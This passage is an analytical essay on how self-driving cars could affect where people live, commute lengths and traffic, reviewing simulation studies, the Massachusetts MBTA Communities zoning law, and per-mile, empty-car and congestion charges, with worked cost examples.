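The case for concentration depends on generous assumptions about the taxis. Gelauff and colleagues keep the price of each way of travelling at its present level, so a door-to-door ride costs no more than a bus ticket. They also assume that extra traffic and better use of road space cancel out. Yet cycling falls from 28% of commutes to 19% in the combined scenario, and many of the former cyclists would be in cars on crowded city streets. Slower streets or higher fares would reduce the cities' advantage. In most American cities, where few people use public transport, improving it would also attract fewer people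 to the centre.

In *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density*, Glaeser gives a broader reason to expect large cities to benefit. People in big, dense areas spend more time travelling, so they gain more when travel becomes less unpleasant. Suppose a Londoner travels for ten hours a week and somebody in a small town for six. If self-driving cars improve each hour by an amount worth $6 to the traveller, the Londoner gains $60 a week and the other person $36. Some people undecided between the two places would then choose London. Glaeser adds that sharing cars is easier in big cities, because more people make similar trips at the same time.

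This is compatible with the flatter bid-rent curve. London could attract people from small towns while its own residents moved towards its outskirts, so the country's population would become more concentrated even as the city spread out. Glaeser acknowledges that the benefit holds only if self-driving cars don't add too much traffic. In a large city, added traffic is the most likely problem.

### Moving one household at a time

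The models described so far compare one settled state with another. Researchers in Munich and Austin instead simulated individual households year by year with a program called SILO. The simulated people marry, have children, change jobs and sometimes look for a new home. Where few homes are vacant, builders add more and rents rise. A second program simulates traffic every ten years and passes the new travel times back to SILO.

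*Impact of autonomous vehicles on household relocation* (Llorca, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) models the Munich region. A household that wants to move first picks a part of the region, then compares 20 vacant homes there by size, quality, price and access to jobs and services. It also considers each worker's commute, and a very long one can rule out an otherwise good home. In the model, self-driving cars appear in 2025 at ten times the price of an ordinary car and cost the same as an ordinary car by 2040.

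With a 40% cut in the value of travel time and no other change, the average commute grows from 25 to 27 minutes and some people move away from the cities. The effect is small partly because many households never move during the simulation and 46% of the region's households have no workers. Another 21% have several workers and need a home that suits more than one commute.

Llorca and colleagues then added parking at home to their model. A central apartment without a parking space is less attractive to people with an ordinary car, but a self-driving car can wait somewhere else. With this effect alone, more people choose the core cities and the average commute falls from 29 to 27 minutes. With parking, easier travel and congestion combined, the population hardly shifts, and the core cities may even gain slightly. The paper's abstract says the average commuting distance would double, but this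 doesn't fit the small changes in commuting time in the results.

How closely the effects cancel depends on numbers that the researchers chose without data. The model assumes that in the areas with the worst parking, an ordinary car without its own space cuts a home's appeal by 90%, while a self-driving car cuts it by 45%. Smaller penalties would offset less of the outward movement. Families in central Munich may also care less about street parking than the model assumes, because they can live without a car.

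In the Munich model, self-driving cars change public transport use far more than they change where people live. Public transport's share of commutes drops from 25% to 6%, whereas in the Boston simulation it lost only about a tenth of its riders. The Munich model lets one self-driving car serve every worker in the household in turn, including those without a licence, but its simulated traffic leaves out the empty trips this would require.

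Wellik and Kockelman (2020), in *Anticipating Land Use Impacts of Self-Driving Vehicles in the Austin, Texas Region*, used a 50% cut and ignored parking. In their model, the region grows from about 769,000 households to 1.8 million over 27 years, so more than half the homes in the final year are new and could be built in different places. Even so, self-driving cars leave the city of Austin with only 5.3% fewer households than it would have without them. About 50,000 households live outside the city instead of inside it, less than 3% of the regional total.

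The average commute in the final year is 8% longer, at 41.6 minutes instead of 38.5, and a third more people commute for over an hour each way. Munich's commutes also grew by 8% before Llorca and colleagues allowed for parking. This agreement suggests that the treatment of parking explains much of the difference in the two studies' conclusions, although the studies use the same program and so are not independent evidence.

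Wellik and Kockelman call the omission of parking a significant limitation. They cite a survey of people likely to move within a few years, in which 10% said self-driving cars would lead them to move farther from the city centre and 15% said closer. In a second scenario, two people share each car and traffic is lighter. Commutes lengthen by only about 3%, while slightly more households leave the city, because faster roads let people live farther away without spending much more time in the car. The paper gives the cut in the value of travel time for this scenario as 25% in one place and 75% in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from sharing.

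### How restful the cars are in the models

Most of these models assume much larger cuts in the value of travel time than surveys support:

| Model | Assumed cut | Easier car travel alone | With other effects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelauff and colleagues | 20% | Cities lose people; home–work distance +16% | Largest cities gain people; home–work distance +26% |
| Llorca and colleagues | 40% | Commuting time +8% | Hardly any shift in population |
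| Wellik and Kockelman | 50% | Commuting time +8%; 5% fewer city households | Parking ignored |
| Zakharenko | 50% | No separate result | Land area +7% |
| Larson and Zhao | 60% | Land area +33% | Land area −12% to +12% with private cars parked at home |

The Sydney survey's preferred model gave a cut of 5%, and the Dallas answers fit a cut of 15% to 30%. Only the Dutch assumption falls within that range. The 60% cut matches one estimate from the Sacramento chauffeur experiment, but that estimate may be too high. Some earlier travel simulations used cuts of up to 100%.

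Llorca and colleagues based their 40% cut in the value of travel time mainly on a study of commuters who work while riding public transport. They also cite the Dallas survey as evidence for a cut of 30% to 68%, but the 68% was that survey's forecast of how far cities could spread.

If the spread in Larson and Zhao's model were proportional to the cut, a 20% cut would enlarge the city by about 11%, instead of the 33% that a 60% cut produces. This estimate is rough, since traffic and building heights don't respond in proportion. A smaller cut would also change the balance between easier travel and parking, because an empty trip home costs the same however restful the ride with a passenger is. With a 20% cut, cars that drive home every morning would make the model city more compact than they do with a 60% cut.

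### How much extra driving the studies predict

The results for traffic vary as widely as those for land. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined earlier estimates and found an average increase in vehicle miles travelled of 5.95%, with 5.3% for shared self-driving cars and 6.9% for unshared ones. Their review, published in *Travel Behaviour and Society*, covers 195 estimates from 26 articles, according to *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026).

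That is far below the 30% to 40% rise in commuting miles in the Boston simulation. It is also below the estimate in an earlier review by researchers in Vienna, who expected an increase of 15% to 59% if a considerable number of people owned self-driving cars, according to Mobility Lab's summary.

The 5.95% figure is a useful check on the most dramatic forecasts, but it shouldn't be taken as the most likely outcome for any particular city. Each article supplied between seven and eight estimates on average, and estimates from the same model tend to share its mistakes. Most of the studies are simulations, and if they made similar assumptions about the value of travel time or where empty cars would go, averaging their results cannot show how people will behave. Nordqvist also points out that a given increase in mileage does not necessarily produce the same increase in congestion.

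### Buildings that outlast the change

Glaeser expects regulation and existing infrastructure to limit the effect of any new transport technology in Europe and the United States. He thinks the form of cities will change most in east Asia and the developing world. A fast-growing city can plan its next districts around self-driving cars without having to alter or replace existing ones, as an old city would.

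Cities tend to keep the form they took when they were growing fastest. Boston is denser than Las Vegas largely because it grew in the era of the streetcar, according to a summary of Glaeser's work by the Lincoln Institute (2022). Boston is still denser, though cars have been common there for a century.

Larson and Zhao's model leaves out existing buildings and builds the whole city from bare ground in each scenario. In the version where self-driving cars park downtown, the share of households in buildings with five or more homes falls from 13.6% to 0.7%. In a city of 450,000 households, about 58,000 would have to leave such buildings, and the owners would have to demolish them or find another use for them. In practice, the owners would cut the rent and people would go on living there. A real city might therefore approach the 33% expansion only over many decades, and only if nothing else changed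 in the meantime.

The forces that make a city denser are subject to the same delay. Mattingly told Lopez that it will take time to redevelop land that cities no longer need for parking. Larson and Zhao note that many land-use rules require parking spaces, so owners may not be able to build on a half-empty car park. Commuters, by contrast, would get an easier ride as soon as they had the car. In a city with strict parking rules and plenty of building land at its edge, housing would probably spread outward somewhat at first, even if redeveloping the parking land later brought people back towards the centre.

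## Massachusetts and the planner's choices: transit housing, road charges and parking

Apartments built this decade will probably outlast several generations of cars, so planners have to decide where to allow them without knowing how residents will commute. Massachusetts has already made that decision with a 2021 law that requires cities and towns on and around Boston's transit network to allow apartments, and builders have started to use it.

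### What the law requires

The law applies to 177 municipalities that have service from the MBTA, the agency that runs Greater Boston's subway and commuter trains, or border a place with service. Boston is exempt. Each municipality must have at least one district where builders can put up multi-family housing as of right, meaning the town can't refuse a project that follows its zoning rules. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3A* sets a minimum density of 15 homes an acre, rules out age limits and, where a town has a station, calls for the district to be within half a mile of it.

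In practice the location rule is looser. Harvard Design Magazine's *Measuring the Success of the MBTA Communities Law* explains that towns with direct train or subway service need to put only half of their rezoned land near a station. Marblehead, north of Boston, could comply by rezoning a golf course on the edge of town.

The size of the district depends on the town's transit service and how many homes it had in 2020. Most towns must rezone 50 acres or 1.5% of their developable land, whichever is smaller, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Multi-Family Zoning Requirement for MBTA Communities*. The number of homes the zoning must allow is at most a quarter of the town's existing stock, and nobody has to build them. To check compliance, officials calculate how many homes would fit if every parcel were built to its limit, regardless of what stands there now. The Commonwealth of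 Massachusetts' *MBTA Communities District Atlas* warns against treating that number as a projection of future housing.

By October 27, 2026, the state had found 159 of the 177 municipalities fully compliant. Some of the others have fought the law. The attorney general sued nine towns in January, and only Marblehead had voted for a compliant plan when Better City's *Policy Update* reviewed the cases a few months later. On September 18, the state's highest court rejected Marshfield's claim that the law is an unfunded mandate. The court had already ruled in early 2025 that the attorney general could enforce the law (Smith 2026, *SJC again upholds MBTA Communities housing law*).

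Building has been slower than rezoning. Early in 2026, Amy Dain of the research group Boston Indicators counted nearly 7,000 homes in more than 100 projects, including homes still waiting for permits, according to the Worcester Business Journal. In September, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office put the number at more than 10,000, or about 56 for each municipality the law covers (*AG Campbell Issues Statement After SJC Rejects Marshfield’s Claims*, 2026). Some of those homes are probably unfinished too.

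### Would homes near stations keep their value?

Shiller asked whether the state wants all this housing beside transit stops if self-driving cars are going to be common. He also told Miller about proposals to spend as much as $55 billion on public transport in Massachusetts, or about $8,000 per resident. Ignoring interest, that is $200 per resident a year if the investment lasts 40 years, or $800 a year if people stop riding after ten.

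His doubt is a much stronger argument against the spending than against the zoning. The law only allows builders to put up apartments near stations. If people stop wanting those apartments, builders will put up fewer of them and the state will have lost little, whereas it could not get back the money spent on a tunnel.

The spending is harder to judge because public transport kept almost nine-tenths of its riders in Shiller's simulation but lost about three-quarters of its share of commutes in the Munich model.

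Miller replies that a train or subway has its own right of way. If self-driving cars fill the roads, a well-run train doesn't slow down, so a home near the station becomes more useful when driving is worst. This defence doesn't cover everything the law allows, since a bus station also counts as a station, and towns that only border a place with service may have no station at all.

Automation could improve the trains too. Shiller suggests running single driverless rail cars every seven minutes in place of longer, less frequent trains. If a four-car train now comes every 28 minutes, a passenger who turns up at random waits 14 minutes on average. Running the four cars separately, at equal intervals, would cut that wait to three and a half minutes. In the earlier example of a suburb with 100 commuters, saving ten minutes would win back the lost riders if the roads stayed badly congested, but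 not if they cleared.

The state also has reasons for the housing that do not depend on train ridership. It wants to lower some of the highest rents in the country and put more people within walking distance of shops and schools. A resident who switches from the train to a robotaxi still benefits from living close in, because at the $1.50 a mile quoted in the Texas survey, a five-mile ride costs $7.50 and a 20-mile ride costs $30.

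### What a charge per mile does to the sum

A government that wants to discourage longer commutes can charge for distance. In the rent-and-commute example, the driver with a self-driving car gained $80 a month by moving to the outer home. The longer commute adds 600 miles a month, so each cent per mile takes $6 from that gain:

| Charge per mile | Extra cost of the outer home per month | Result of moving, after saving $500 in rent |
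|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80 better off |
| 2.5 cents | $15 | $65 better off |
| 13.3 cents | $80 | No difference |
| 15 cents | $90 | $10 worse off |
| 20 cents | $120 | $40 worse off |

At 20 cents, the driver is exactly as reluctant to move as before the car could drive itself. The charge that cancels the relief is the fall in the value of travel time divided by the speed:

charge per mile = (*v* − *w*) / *s*

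where *v* is the value of an hour in an ordinary car, *w* its value in a self-driving car and *s* the speed in miles an hour. Here the value falls by $6 an hour and the speed is 30 miles an hour, which gives the 20 cents. On a freeway at 60 miles an hour it would be 10 cents, and on city streets at 15 it would be 40. A flat charge is therefore hardest on fast outer roads and lightest on slow central ones, where an extra car usually does the most harm to other people's journeys.

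The 15 cents comes from a Washington, D.C., council bill that would charge robotaxi operators that amount for every mile their vehicles travel. The bill would also limit each company to 200 vehicles at first, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*. To add more, a company would need a plan for reducing empty trips, among other things. Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026) says the money would go to the Metro and to ride-hailing drivers who lose work. The bill was still pending in July, and Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026) said a vote was possible in the fall.

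The D.C. charge also covers empty miles, so it would cost passengers more than 15 cents for each mile they ride. If 44% of a robotaxi's miles are empty, roughly Waymo's recent share in California, the operator has to recover about 27 cents from each mile with a passenger.

The 2.5 cents was the starting rate in an earlier Massachusetts bill on self-driving cars, according to the Worcester Business Journal. The bill allowed lower rates for people on low incomes, off-peak travel and places without public transport, and higher rates for miles driven empty and daytime travel in badly congested zones.

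Other proposals are mainly meant to replace fuel tax, which drivers of electric cars don't pay. Abdelhalim estimates in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* that ordinary SUVs driving the 66.7 million miles Waymo drove in California in 2025 would have raised over $2.7 million in fuel tax. That is about four cents a mile, or $24 a month on the outer home's extra 600 miles. He objects to the flat annual fee on electric cars in a bill before the US House of Representatives, because a household that drives little would pay as much for its car as a company would for a robotaxi. A flat fee also wouldn't discourage a longer commute.

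The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.1925* would charge electric cars by the mile from January 2027, using the odometer reading at each inspection. This is simple to run, but an odometer doesn't record when a car was driven or whether anyone was in it. A 2026 bill in the Oregon Legislature would also charge electric and hybrid cars by the mile, but owners could choose to pay a flat annual fee instead. People with the longest commutes would have the most reason to choose it.

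### Who would bear the charge

Suppose the inner home is five miles from work and the outer one is 20. At 15 cents a mile, commuting costs $30 a month in charges from the inner home and $120 from the outer one. That $120 is 3% of income for a household that takes home $4,000 a month and 1% for one that takes home $12,000.

Many households live far out because they couldn't afford to live closer. They may have signed a lease or taken out a mortgage expecting driving to stay cheap, and they can't avoid the charge without moving again. A discount for places without public transport would help them, but it would also lower the charge in many of the places where a city is most likely to spread.

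Over time, rents would adjust and pass some of the cost to other people. In the ten-mile model city, self-driving cars cut the monthly cost of living one mile farther out by $8, which left every tenant $80 a month better off. Living that extra mile out adds 40 miles of driving a month, so a charge of 20 cents a mile would add the $8 back. Rents would return to their old pattern, and tenants would lose the whole $80.

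The money hasn't disappeared. If households are spread evenly over the land, the government collects an average of about $53 a month from each. Returning it in equal shares would leave tenants with $53 of the original $80, and the other $27 or so would go to landlords through higher rents. People who own the homes they live in would not all come out the same. An owner at the edge would pay $80 and get $53 back, while an owner at the centre would get $53, pay nothing and have a more valuable home. (All of this leaves out the benefit of quicker roads.)

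How the government spends the revenue therefore matters as much as the rate. The households that pay the most will get the least in return if the money goes to trains that don't reach the outer suburbs.

### Charging for empty cars and busy roads

On September 15, 2026, Smart Growth America, a US organisation that campaigns for compact development, proposed an escalating fee on self-driving cars with no passenger. Its article *Charge empty cars what they cost us* calls for charging by the mile and by the minute, with higher rates at busy times and in busy places. The fee would rise with inflation and would apply to robotaxi operators now and to private owners later.

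Charging by the minute matters because a circling car covers few miles in an hour. At ten miles an hour, with running costs of about 23 cents a mile as in the rent-and-commute example, circling costs $2.33 an hour. Abdelhalim's estimates of what Waymo would have paid to park between trips work out at roughly $5 to $8 an hour, so circling is cheaper. A fee of 15 cents a mile would raise the cost of circling to only $3.83 an hour. In 2021, New York's city council studied a fee of 11 cents a minute for ride-hailing cars waiting without a passenger in Manhattan's congestion zone. The city never introduced it, but a fee at that rate would raise the cost of circling to $8.93 an hour, making parking cheaper.

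For a privately owned car, a fee on empty miles could slightly encourage living farther out. Suppose parking near the office costs $200 a month. Without a fee, sending the car home each day costs about $47 a month from the inner home and $187 from the outer one, so both households do it. With a fee of 15 cents per empty mile, the inner household still sends its car home, for $77, which is $30 more than before. The outer household would pay $307, so it parks downtown for $200, which is only $13 more than before.

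The fee then costs the inner household $30 a month and the outer household $13, which makes the outer home $17 a month more attractive by comparison. It removes 800 empty miles a month from the roads, as intended, but it also leaves a car downtown on land that could hold homes or offices, as in the version of Larson and Zhao's model where the city grew by a third.

A congestion charge applies to every car on a busy road. In the suburb with 100 commuters, 59 ended up going by car, and each additional car slowed everyone by half a minute. Each car therefore delayed the other 58 people by a total of 29 minutes. At $14 an hour, a charge that covers this harm would be about $6.80 per trip. The charge should be the same for empty and full cars, because they cause the same delay. Each minute of delay does less harm when people mind the ride less. At $20 an hour instead of $14, the same delay would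 be worth $9.70.

Manhattan already charges drivers to enter its southern part. Miller says that after the charge began, the subway filled with former drivers and became more pleasant, because passengers who behave badly are less of a problem on a busy train. If he is right, a congestion charge could help public transport keep its passengers even without faster trains.

### Parking, growth limits and homes near work

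Parking requirements for new buildings affect the rent near work. At the Massachusetts law's minimum of 15 homes an acre, each home has about 270 square metres of land. Two parking spaces, at the 31 square metres per car that Zakharenko used, take up 23% of it. At 60 homes an acre, they would take up 92%, and the builder would have to pay for a garage or build fewer homes. Dropping the requirement makes homes near jobs cheaper to build, but neighbours may find their streets full of parked cars if the new residents keep as many cars as before.

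A limit on outward growth affects which homes exist but leaves the commute as easy as before. Just as many people still want to live far out, so they bid up the rent of the homes already there. In the rent-and-commute example, an $80 rise in the outer rent would cancel the driver's gain from moving. A charge of 13.3 cents would also cancel it, but the government would collect the charge, whereas the owners of outer homes receive the higher rent. Builders may also go to towns beyond the limit, which a self-driving car makes easier to reach.

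Building more homes near work narrows the rent gap. If inner rents fell enough to cut the saving from living farther out from $500 to $420, the driver with the self-driving car would again have no reason to move, and would pay $80 less in rent. Under the 13.3-cent charge, the same driver would pay the old rent and an extra $27 a month to commute from the inner home. New homes require spending on construction and school places, and some neighbours object to them. They also take years to affect rents, and 56 homes per municipality will not close a gap of hundreds of dollars.

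### The case for letting people live farther out

A longer commute, which most of these measures treat as a problem, may be an improvement for the person who chooses it. In the example, an hour's travel costs $27 in an ordinary car and $21 in a self-driving one, including running costs. For the same generalised cost, a commuter can go 29% farther at the same speed, and the area within reach grows by 65%. The number of choices would grow by less, because homes and jobs thin out towards the edge of a city, but a worker could still consider employers who used to be too far away.

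People who can't drive, like the Sacramento commuter with a disability, would gain the most from self-driving cars. They would also pay any charge on distance, and they have fewer alternatives than anyone else.

Tenants who never move could also gain, through lower rents near the centre. A policy that keeps everyone living near the centre protects landlords there from competition with cheaper places. Massachusetts says it is allowing more apartments because rents are high, and easier travel to cheaper towns would be another way to lower them.

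These are good arguments against taxing distance for its own sake. They are much weaker against charging for delay, since a commuter who moves out and slows down 58 other people gains partly at their expense. The gains also go only to people who can afford the car or the fare, and at least early on, most of them will have high incomes.

### What planners can settle before the cars arrive

Allowing apartments near jobs and stations and dropping parking requirements where land is expensive both make sense whether the value of travel time falls by 5% or by 60%. A city can also set a congestion charge without a forecast, because it can measure the delay on its roads and change the price when traffic changes. A mileage charge that only replaces lost fuel tax doesn't require a forecast either.

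The right mileage charge to offset the relief of not driving, however, depends on how large that relief is. For someone who values an hour at $20 and travels at 30 miles an hour, the charge should be about 3 cents a mile if the relief is worth 5% of that value, as in the preferred Sydney model, and 40 cents if it is worth 60%, as in one estimate from the chauffeur experiment. The case for a growth limit also rests on uncertain estimates, as does the case for a rail line that needs 40 years of passengers to be worth its cost. Planners have good reason to wait for better evidence before deciding on these measures, particularly evidence on what households do once they own a self-driving car.

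Massachusetts has some time to plan for driverless cars. After unions objected, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. A group led by Jamey Tesler, a former state transportation secretary, wants the state to set up oversight now and put the transportation department in charge, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (2026).

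A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to providing multimodal transportation technologies* (2025), would bar state agencies and local governments from imposing taxes or fees specific to self-driving cars. It might still allow a charge on all cars, but probably not a fee on cars driving empty.

Legislators could instead put the power to charge into the law that first allows the cars, even if the rate starts at zero. Households could then allow for a possible charge when comparing a cheap home 20 miles out with an expensive one nearby, rather than learning of it after they have moved, when they could only pay it or move again.
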